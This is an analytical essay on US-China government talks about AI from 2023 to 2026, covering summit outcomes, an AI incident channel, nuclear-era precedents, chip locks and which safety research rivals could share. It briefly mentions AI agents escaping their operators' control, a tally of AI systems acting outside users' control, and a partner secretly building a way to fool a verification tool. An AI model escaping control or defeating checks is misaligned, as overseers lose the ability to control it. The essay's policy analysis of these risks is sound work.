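President Joe Biden and Xi agreed to start the talks when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, according to Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). The two sides met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team, and Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese team.

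The two teams wanted to discuss different things. The Americans brought technical experts and wanted to compare ways of testing AI models and managing their risks. The Chinese team, led by diplomats but including officials from other ministries, wanted to talk about American export controls on advanced chips. Afterwards the White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and Beijing said it had objected to American restrictions. Both called the meeting "constructive" (Xu and Yang, 2024, *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation*), but neither announced any results. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the meeting as a "setting up the table" meeting.

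Neither team could do much about the issues the other raised, because experts on testing models cannot relax export controls and diplomats usually cannot explain why a test failed. The American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories had made more progress in the 1990s, partly because their scientists met with each other.

In August 2024 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, in Beijing. China's account of the meeting, translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, pointed to a second round of talks on AI, but Biden left office before it took place. The two governments also cooperated a little at the United Nations that year, where each co-sponsored the other's General Assembly resolution on AI.

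Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can check whether the other keeps to this, but it is fairly believable because neither leader had much reason to want a computer to start a nuclear war without him. The commitment covers only the decision, so a president who ordered a counterattack because of an AI system's false warning of incoming missiles would not have broken it.

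### Three summits in 2026

Official AI talks stopped when Trump returned to office in January 2025. His administration mostly treated AI as a race, and his vice-president, J.D. Vance, told a summit in Paris that February that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". But Trump and Xi then met three times in 2026, and AI came up each time. Their governments described the results differently:

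| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A protocol to keep the most powerful models away from criminals and other non-state actors | A dialogue on AI between the two governments |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November, and a channel for "AI incidents" |
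| Shenzhen, November | "Minimum guardrails" for AI, and a human involved in any major military operation | Closer communication to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control |

In May, Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, gave the American account and named the danger he had in mind. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed the dialogue five days later without naming a danger. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he said the two leading AI powers needed to promote the technology's development and improve its governance. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) presented the summit as a success for American workers, farmers and industry.

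Neither government has explained in much detail why it changed course. Bessent's worry about criminals suggests one reason, since a model that is good at finding software flaws is dangerous if criminals use it, whichever country built it. Trump and Xi also wanted their relationship to look stable, and AI was a new subject for an announcement.

Bessent and the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September, mainly to discuss tariffs. China's commerce ministry said afterwards that the two sides had also held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In Bessent's account, reported in Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), they had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency line. He wanted the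 two sides to agree on what the main risks were, such as AI agents that escape their operators' control.

Putting AI into the trade talks solved one of the problems of the Geneva talks. Bessent and He could speak for their presidents, and the two sides were already used to meeting, since New York was the eighth round of these consultations. But few trade negotiators know how to test an AI model. The schedule was also so tight that both governments left the specific questions until November, according to a person involved on the Chinese side cited in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to Chinese state media.

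Another weakness of the arrangement is that a trade dispute could now end the AI talks too. This is a realistic worry because China called off several unrelated sets of talks in August 2022 over a visit to Taiwan. The current trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027.

Xi arrived in Washington three days after the New York meeting. At the White House, he called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Both governments published their agreements at the end of the visit, the United States in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and China through outlets such as Xinhua, in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

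The White House said both leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but China kept using "AI" in its statements. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI of every kind. Most other people use "superintelligence" for AI much more capable than humans. An "SI incident" can therefore involve an ordinary chatbot, but the ban on superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders wants would not apply to ordinary chatbots.

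### What the incident channel still lacks

Each government described the AI incident channel in one sentence. The White House did not say what would count as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The Americans had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. It is also unclear what kind of notice each side would give (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Neither government has said whether the country that receives an alert must answer it.

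The 1963 memorandum on the Moscow hotline specified the cables and machines and required each government to deliver messages to its leader. The line opened ten weeks after the signing. By the same point after the Washington summit, neither the United States nor China appears to have said that the AI channel was working.

It is also unclear who would staff the line. Bessent negotiated for the United States, but his Treasury Department has no particular expertise in AI accidents. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests AI models and could at least judge whether a Chinese warning made technical sense. No Chinese agency has clearly taken responsibility for the line, according to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu.

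According to Huxiu, the main disagreement is over who decides whether an incident is serious enough to report. The site cites the CLTR, a British research group that recorded 306 cases of AI systems acting outside their users' control in July 2026, or about ten a day. Some limit is clearly necessary, because two governments that reported every such case to each other would soon stop reading the reports.

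But if each side decides for itself which incidents are serious, silence is hard to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the other country has a 20% chance of a serious AI incident in any given month. If the two governments have agreed on a list of reportable incidents and report 90% of them, a month without a message lowers the chance that one occurred to about 2%. If each reports only what it considers a threat, and that is 30% of serious incidents, a silent month lowers the chance only to about 15%. A government that then saw something strange on its networks could not assume that the other side would have warned it about an accident.

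A government also has to learn of an incident before it can warn another government. Most advanced models belong to companies, so an alert between governments can be no faster than a company's report to its own authorities. Since January 2026, a California law has required the developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Fifteen days is far too long for a warning meant to prevent a crisis. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could try cooperating with China first, because the federal government might move slowly. That would probably help build habits of cooperation, but a state cannot speak for the American military.

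The closest case to a real test is a near miss that CNN reported on 18 September and Huxiu retells. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at the US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to help assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. According to the chatbot's report, the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese spokesman said he was not aware of the matter.

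Huxiu suggests that this story pushed the two governments into an agreement a few days later. It may have added urgency, but Bessent had talked about a protocol in May, and Reuters reported plans for AI talks in July. An AI incident channel also probably wouldn't have stopped the boarding. The officers who ordered the mission believed the report, so they didn't know there was an AI incident to announce. They would have had to ask Beijing about the ship itself, which is normally done through a military hotline. The channel would have been more useful after a boarding, if the Americans had been willing to send the faulty report with their apology and show the Chinese how the mistake had happened.

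### What was agreed in Shenzhen?

Bessent described a much fuller agenda for the next meeting than anything in the September statements when he spoke in New York on 10 November. He said the two sides expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They would also discuss how to keep human judgment in command, and he said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for warnings of serious incidents. The purpose was to guard against shared risks and to prevent a misunderstanding "between our two systems".

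Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. Trump told NBC that they had discussed SI and thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Neither government seems to have published an account of the separate AI dialogue due that month, so it is unclear whether officials discussed testing methods or even held a proper session.

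The next day Bessent told the television network CNBC that the presidents had agreed on something more specific. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first promise is much broader. Many warships carry guns that detect and shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for an order, because a sailor would be too slow, and the first promise might rule out such weapons if they used AI. The second would change very little, since presidents and generals already approve major operations. Bessent probably meant the second, because he used it again later in the interview.

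Beijing's account was vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi wants the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", but it does not mention military decisions or the incident channel. After Lima, by contrast, both governments had published the same point about nuclear weapons. Bessent had no obvious reason to invent an agreement, and Xi's phrase is broad enough to include one. Still, a Chinese officer who read Xinhua's report would not learn of any new obligation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work.

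The two presidents plan to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. On 5 December the Russian outlet Lenta.ru reported that Trump had told Fox News Xi would attend. The two leaders still have to settle the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, so AI may get little of their time. The summit itself is unlikely to add much on AI. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that the American hosts had cut back its agenda, and Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

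### Chips, theft and global rules

China would like better access to American chips, and some Americans worry that Trump will trade them for promises about safety. He has already bargained over chips. In December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. The United States could not take back chips traded for safety commitments if China broke its word, and Chinese companies could use them to train the models that worried Washington.

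Greer said that chip controls were not on the agenda in September, according to Huxiu. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls. The new rules also restricted Chinese customers' access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, where customers can rent computing power. On the same day, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had signed with nine other countries. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said that nobody should divide AI along ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles, according to China News Service.

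Xi met Trump in Shenzhen anyway. China had put off nuclear talks in July 2024 because of arms sales to Taiwan, but it has not so far put off AI talks because of chips. One explanation is that it considers the AI talks useful. Another is that Xi, as host, did not want to spoil his own summit. Chips may also be less useful for bargaining than hawks on either side assume. Bessent said on 20 November that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy, but that Chinese companies had ordered few because they were trying to develop their own.

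Keeping chips out of the talks seems right when the subject is warnings about incidents. Both countries benefit from these warnings, so neither should need a concession to take part. Keeping chips out would be harder in talks on a treaty to limit AI development. China is behind the United States in the most advanced models, and a freeze would keep it behind, so Beijing would probably want something valuable in return.

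American officials also fear theft. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of "distillation", or copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. China rejected the accusations and attended the New York talks twelve days later. In November Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, resigned over his relationship with a businesswoman whom US security services reportedly suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the spying claims a smear, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that secrets had leaked. Bessent said the presidents did not discuss the matter.

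All of this happened outside the official dialogue, but it affects what Americans will be willing to say there. If a government shares the questions it uses to test whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon, it also reveals which steps in making the weapon its experts think are hardest. It could more safely explain how it chooses its testers or how many attempts it gives them. Bessent's phrase "best practices" covers both kinds of sharing, so someone will have to list what can be shared before engineers meet.

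Chinese commentators also doubt American motives. Asia Times (2026) reported in the summer that, according to state media and other commentators, Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race. In July China had announced AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the developing world. The commentators expected American controls on China's AI industry to tighten regardless of the talks, as they did with the measures of 16 November. Bessent had told Americans in May that China was interested in talks because the United States was ahead. Each country's public has therefore heard that the other side agreed to talk out of weakness, which makes the talks easier to defend at home but provides little basis for trust.

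The two governments disagree most openly about rules for the rest of the world. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Three days after the Washington summit ended, the Chinese foreign ministry said it wanted to continue the talks but also stressed the central role of the United Nations in governing AI, according to Xinhua. This dispute need not delay a link between the two capitals, but it would matter if China insisted on bringing the results of the talks to the UN, where it has many more supporters on AI than the United States does.

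### What should the talks cover?

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* makes the most modest proposal. It calls for the two countries to regularly exchange information and research on how to assess and reduce the risks of AI models, without trading concessions. "Red lines" and limits on releasing models could come later, once the two sides had rebuilt some trust, and any talks on export controls would be separate. This plan would require little of either side and would be hard to object to. But the meetings could repeat the Geneva talks, with each side describing its own policies, and hardly anyone would notice if they stopped.

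Some Chinese specialists have similar ambitions. One Tsinghua scholar, quoted by the newsletter AI Safety in China, calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and prefers narrow subjects, such as technical exchanges on safety testing and ways to communicate about AI incidents. She worries that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. (A link between governments is well suited to that problem, provided the country whose system has failed knows about it.)

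An article from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (Tsinghua CISS) suggests beginning with the risk that terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors could use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. This is close to what Bessent described in May, so it looks like the easiest place for the two governments to agree. Agreement may still be difficult because Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download, and nobody can take back a copy once a criminal has it. A serious effort to keep powerful models away from criminals would therefore require much bigger changes from China's AI industry than from American companies that keep their models on their own computers.

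Other plans pay more attention to what happens after an accident. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the American think tank IAPS, proposes that the two governments agree on definitions, share information routinely, write procedures for notifying each other and review incidents together afterwards. These reviews would closely resemble the yearly meetings at which American and Soviet admirals went through each other's complaints. Those meetings gave officers a reason to keep records and a place to ask for changes, which a telephone line for AI accidents would not provide.

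Yuyuan Tantian goes further, calling for a shared scale for grading risks, a list of incidents that each side must report, a deadline for reporting them, and some consequence for a government that fails to report. Beijing has usually avoided such firm obligations in its military agreements with Washington, so these demands are surprising from an account so close to the Chinese state. But the account does not make official policy, and strict rules may be easy to demand before anyone has drafted them. A Chinese official who seriously proposed them would also have to accept that Americans will ask for proof, because Beijing has been slow to report epidemics.

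A few days after the Shenzhen meeting, Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent had already offered to compare methods of testing models before release. Agreeing on requirements is a bigger step, because each government would have to impose them on its own companies. If someone could check compliance, such an agreement would also give American firms some assurance that a Chinese competitor could not get ahead by skipping the tests.

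Sanders's proposal, a treaty banning superintelligence, goes the furthest. It would directly address the danger he fears, whereas a warning system only helps after something has gone wrong. But it would require both governments to define superintelligence, restrain their most valuable companies and find a way to detect violations. Xi has said that AI must always remain under human control, which is compatible with such a treaty but does not commit him to one. BigGo Finance reported that Trump said, on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, that he opposed strong regulation to control or suppress SI and would not allow it.

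## How far do the older precedents apply to AI?

When Sanders asked for a treaty banning superintelligence, he cited Reagan's negotiations with Gorbachev. People who want more modest talks tend to cite the hotline or the locks on nuclear weapons. These precedents are fairly good evidence that a government can discuss a shared danger with a rival without doing anything improper, but much weaker evidence that a particular agreement on AI would work, because most of the differences between AI and nuclear weapons make limits and inspections harder, but not conversation.

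### The argument and its critics

The argument from precedent is roughly that talks about AI are acceptable and worth trying because rival governments held lawful and often useful talks about nuclear danger, and AI poses a comparable danger to both the United States and China. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says that Washington cooperated with Moscow and Beijing on nuclear, biological and chemical arms "not from altruism but from self-preservation".

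A few clear cases are enough to show that talking to a rival about shared dangers is acceptable. Kennedy, Nixon and Reagan all discussed such dangers with communist dictatorships, which disproves the belief that no respectable American president would. Showing that AI talks are worth trying also requires knowing how often earlier talks helped, what their drawbacks were, and whether AI is similar enough to expect the same results.

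Hardly anyone denies that the old talks took place. People who invoke the Logan Act say such talks are illegal, but they have little legal support. Jack Butler objects on moral grounds that earlier governments were not necessarily right to hold such talks. Historical examples can't settle that question, but he does need to say whether Reagan was wrong too. Dodge and Hochberg deny that agreements with such governments were useful. Dean Cheng, the specialist on China's space programme, denies that China resembles the Soviet Union. Senator Blumenthal and Joe Grogan could accept that the old talks were lawful, right and useful, and that China is comparable, yet still oppose talks now, because they think the harm from stolen technology or in status will outweigh the benefits.

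Trump disputes the claim that AI is comparably dangerous. According to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. He still agreed to the AI incident channel, so a president evidently doesn't have to believe AI could threaten humanity to want warning of smaller accidents.

### Where AI differs from nuclear weapons

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and lists the differences between nuclear technology and AI that critics raise. The European Leadership Network's *From nuclear stability to AI safety* accepts several of these differences but says they are not a reason to disengage. I think this is mostly right, though some of the differences are reasons against having certain conversations.

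Companies, not governments, build most advanced AI, so an agreement between governments about how developers behave needs domestic laws to back it up. This makes an agreement harder to keep but not impossible. Private firms make most of the world's chemicals, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons still inspects their plants. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, note that it can also send inspectors at very short notice to a country that another member accuses, and that the accused government may not refuse. Governments can still hold talks about privately built AI, but the talks should include people who have tested models, because officials who have not will learn little from each other.

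Software is also far easier to copy than a bomb. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) regards the speed of spread as the key difference from nuclear technology. Fission needs rare materials and complicated plants, whereas a model spreads cheaply once its developer releases the weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. This counts heavily against any agreement to keep an ability in the hands of a few states. It is a reason to talk sooner, because a criminal with a downloaded model threatens both countries. (Some of the researchers Hatz reviews would control chips instead, since inspectors can at least count them.)

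Safety research may also make AI more capable, which is a more serious problem for talks because they could pass that knowledge to the other side. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers that score well. The method can make a model less likely to help a criminal, but it also makes the model more useful and would work just as well for teaching it Communist Party ideology. A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks could also help somebody train it to do so. RAND therefore prefers talks on subjects such as incident reporting, where it thinks the United States could learn from China's experience.

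Sheehan (2026) goes further in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, and would probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. But nobody can measure either figure with much confidence, and a general who trusts a safer model may use it for more tasks. RAND concedes that Chinese researchers would probably discover most American methods themselves, but thinks that a lead of even a few months could matter. Refusing to talk may not preserve that lead, however. One study in Hatz's review notes that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs under heavy secrecy.

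AI incidents can be hard to recognise. Satellites can detect a large missile launch, but the victim of a malfunctioning AI system may mistake it for a cyberattack, and the system's owner may not notice anything. An agreement to report incidents is therefore hard to enforce, because a government that broke it might never be caught. The same confusion makes an explanation more valuable but harder to believe. The two governments could agree in advance which records a country should send with its explanation, so that the other has evidence to check.

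There is also no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI system is, whereas nuclear negotiators could count missiles and limit tests to 150 kilotons. Even so, American and Soviet experts argued for years about how to convert seismic readings into kilotons, and working together helped them settle the question. The lack of a measure for AI is therefore an obstacle to limits, but also a good subject for talks, provided the right people take part. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds, the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process".

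Finally, the two sides may not agree that the danger is real. Hatz et al. point out that nothing comparable to Hiroshima has yet happened with AI. This is probably the most serious difference for talks, because a government that thinks a danger is imaginary will see warnings about it as a trick to slow that government down. But Washington and Beijing do not have to agree on every danger. Both have reason to fear criminals with powerful models, whatever they think about superintelligence.

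Sheehan argues that talks can also show whether the other side has thought seriously about a danger. An official can falsely claim that his country tests for it, but he will then struggle to answer detailed questions. This is a good point about competence, but talks reveal much less about intentions, as Sheehan accepts. For example, the Soviet biologists who understood anthrax best were making weapons out of it.

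### Which safety research could rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues compared the risks of cooperating with a rival on four kinds of technical AI safety work. They asked whether each kind would advance the world's most capable AI, help the rival in particular, expose other secrets, or give a hostile partner a chance to do damage.

Verification research develops ways to check claims about AI, such as a company's statement of how much computing power it used. Protocols are written procedures, which can define what counts as a reportable incident. Infrastructure means shared software or computers for safety research, and evaluations test what a model can do.

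| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

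Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols suit rivals better than the other two. They consider protocols safest because these mostly record what both sides already know. Verification is a bit riskier. An inspector in a data centre may learn how its security works, and a partner who helps design a checking tool could build in a secret way to fool it. The Open Skies Treaty offers a precedent for handling the first problem, as it let countries fly over each other's territory but only with approved sensors of limited resolution. For the second, the researchers suggest publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find flaws.

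Evaluations are riskier partly because testers look for ways to get the best performance out of a model. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their systems. A rival that learned a similar technique at a joint testing session could use it to improve its own models.

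The ratings are the researchers' judgments, and the study does not compare the benefits of the four areas. This is a significant gap because the safest subject may well not be the most useful. Sheehan thinks ways of testing for dangerous abilities are among the most valuable things the two countries could share, and Bessent has named testing as a subject for the talks. Sheehan suggests discussing general approaches to testing if the details prove too sensitive.

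The top rating for protocols also depends on the judgment that Chinese misuse of international standards is the exception. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that governments and companies use these standards to their own advantage, and they give a Chinese example. Bessent might dispute their judgment, since he objected to the Sanders panel because another country might set the global standard for AI. Some of the researchers have a stake in cooperation. Saad Siddiqui, one of the two lead authors, works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

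### A permissive action link for AI

The idea of a permissive action link (PAL) for AI is a good test of the nuclear comparison because it is specific enough to be shown wrong. The closest equivalent is a lock on AI chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences in the form of cryptographic keys. Each key unlocks a chip for a fixed amount of computing, after which the chip shuts down or slows until its operator gets another key.

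Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and each licence covers 10²¹ operations. Someone who steals the chip just after a renewal can use it for a million seconds, or about twelve days. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take 100,000 licences, so the issuer would have a good chance of noticing. The comparison with PALs works well up to this point, because the licence also makes a physical object less useful to a thief without making it more powerful.

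The comparison with PALs works less well for the model itself. A PAL protects the weapon, but a licence protects only the machine on which a model runs, and a thief who has copied the weights can run them on any chip without a lock. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a partial solution, a secure processor that would encrypt the weights before they left the chip, so that only chosen devices could read them. This could protect a secret model, but not one that a company has already published for anyone to download.

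It also matters who controls the locks. The state that owns a nuclear weapon sets the code, but the same proposal would let anyone from a chip's owner to "a quorum of states" set the chip's rules. If China controlled the locks on its own chips, they would be truly equivalent to PALs, and Washington could describe the principle and let Chinese engineers build their own. If several governments controlled them, the locks would serve to enforce a treaty, and Beijing would worry about a hidden switch, as Pakistan did. China already has similar worries about Nvidia's H20 chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned the company over suspicions that someone could track the chips or shut them down remotely, which Nvidia denied.

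Permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on nuclear weapons, guard against people such as a thief or a rogue officer. A lock on AI chips could help against thieves and rogue insiders too. But many AI scientists are more afraid that a system its owners have authorised will act against their wishes. A lock would help with that only if it blocked models that lacked particular safeguards, and someone would first have to know which safeguards work.

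Methods of making a model itself safer resemble the later, more complex PALs more than the first ones, and Ding's four cases suggest that rivals need years of contact to share such methods. RAND concludes from his work that American and Chinese specialists should start meeting before they have anything important to share. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) likewise want the two governments to get into the habit of talking before they need to.

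The PAL precedent is more limited than people who cite it sometimes suggest. The United States shared only the principle with the Soviet Union, although Bucknall and colleagues write that it shared "basic designs". The precedent therefore supports publishing a simple idea that makes both sides safer, but it is poor support for joint engineering on the most advanced models. According to RAND, American policymakers also held back from giving Pakistan PALs because they feared it would then keep its weapons at higher readiness, a concern that critics of AI talks would recognise.

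### What the comparisons get wrong

Wasil and colleagues examined five arrangements: the inspections meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, the American-Russian treaties on long-range weapons, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which governments coordinate export controls. They found a violation, or at least an accusation of bad faith, in every one. The best-known violation is the Soviet biological weapons programme. Syria used chemical weapons after joining the convention against them, and critics accuse Russia of blocking updates to the Wassenaar lists.

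This is weaker support for Dodge and Hochberg than it seems, because Wasil and colleagues went looking for a case of non-compliance in each arrangement. Their result shows that cheating happens, but not how often. They also mention that Washington and Moscow settled earlier disputes over long-range weapons through diplomacy and a joint commission. The United States is sometimes the one that walks away, as it did in 2018 when it left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied.

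Their main lesson is that verification is essential. That is sensible for treaties, though their cases also show how much inspectors can miss. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and Syria had accepted inspections. More importantly, all five arrangements restrict something that governments want to have or sell, and none is mainly for warning a rival about accidents. Someone who applies these cases to the AI incident channel will therefore overestimate the need for inspectors. Using the Moscow hotline as a model for a ban on superintelligence would lead them to underestimate it.

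Hatz defends nuclear comparisons by saying that critics misunderstand their purpose. A failed policy can be instructive even if AI is nothing like uranium. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Beijing might take a similar view of a freeze on AI development while American companies are ahead.

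She also credits nuclear history with making ambitious proposals easier to discuss, which is true, but it makes bad proposals easier to discuss as well. Her sample probably makes the comparison look more useful than it is. She searched only for works in English and included only those that used a nuclear case or theory to make recommendations about AI, which scholars who thought the comparison useless would seldom write.

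### Why the famous cases mislead

Even if AI were exactly like nuclear weapons, the history would be hard to learn from because the cases people remember are not typical. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rivals use a communication channel in 100 crises. It helps in 10, does harm in 10 and makes no difference in 80. Historians write about half of the crises in which the channel mattered, but only one in twenty of the others. Readers then hear of 14 crises. The channel helped in five, did harm in five and made no difference in four. They will conclude that channels help more than a third of the time and do harm just as often, when the true figure for each is a tenth. This selection can therefore mislead both supporters and critics of talks.

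Secrecy makes the sample less reliable. Governments hide some successes because the concessions behind them would be embarrassing, as Washington did with its promise to remove the missiles from Turkey. They hide failures for similar reasons. American archives are also much more open than Russian or Chinese ones. The sample has no cases of the most extreme failure, and if a misunderstood hotline message had started a nuclear war, few historians would have survived to write about it.

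Nobody can observe how the same crisis would have gone without a hotline. Comparing crises with and without hotlines helps little, because governments do not set them up at random. They often do so after a bad scare, when they would probably have been more careful anyway, so the hotline looks more effective than it is. They then use it mostly in the worst crises, which makes it look less effective. There is no good reason to think these two errors cancel out.

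The most reliable evidence links a particular message to a particular decision. Wang Bingnan wrote in his memoirs that the American assurance of June 1962 had influenced Beijing, and John Lehman described Soviet harassment that stopped after American officers complained about it. Such cases can show that talking to an enemy sometimes works, but not how often. There is almost no such evidence for AI yet. The American and Chinese governments could start to collect it by logging every alert on the incident channel, when the reply came, and what the recipient did next. We know how long Kosygin waited for an answer in June 1967 because similar records were kept.
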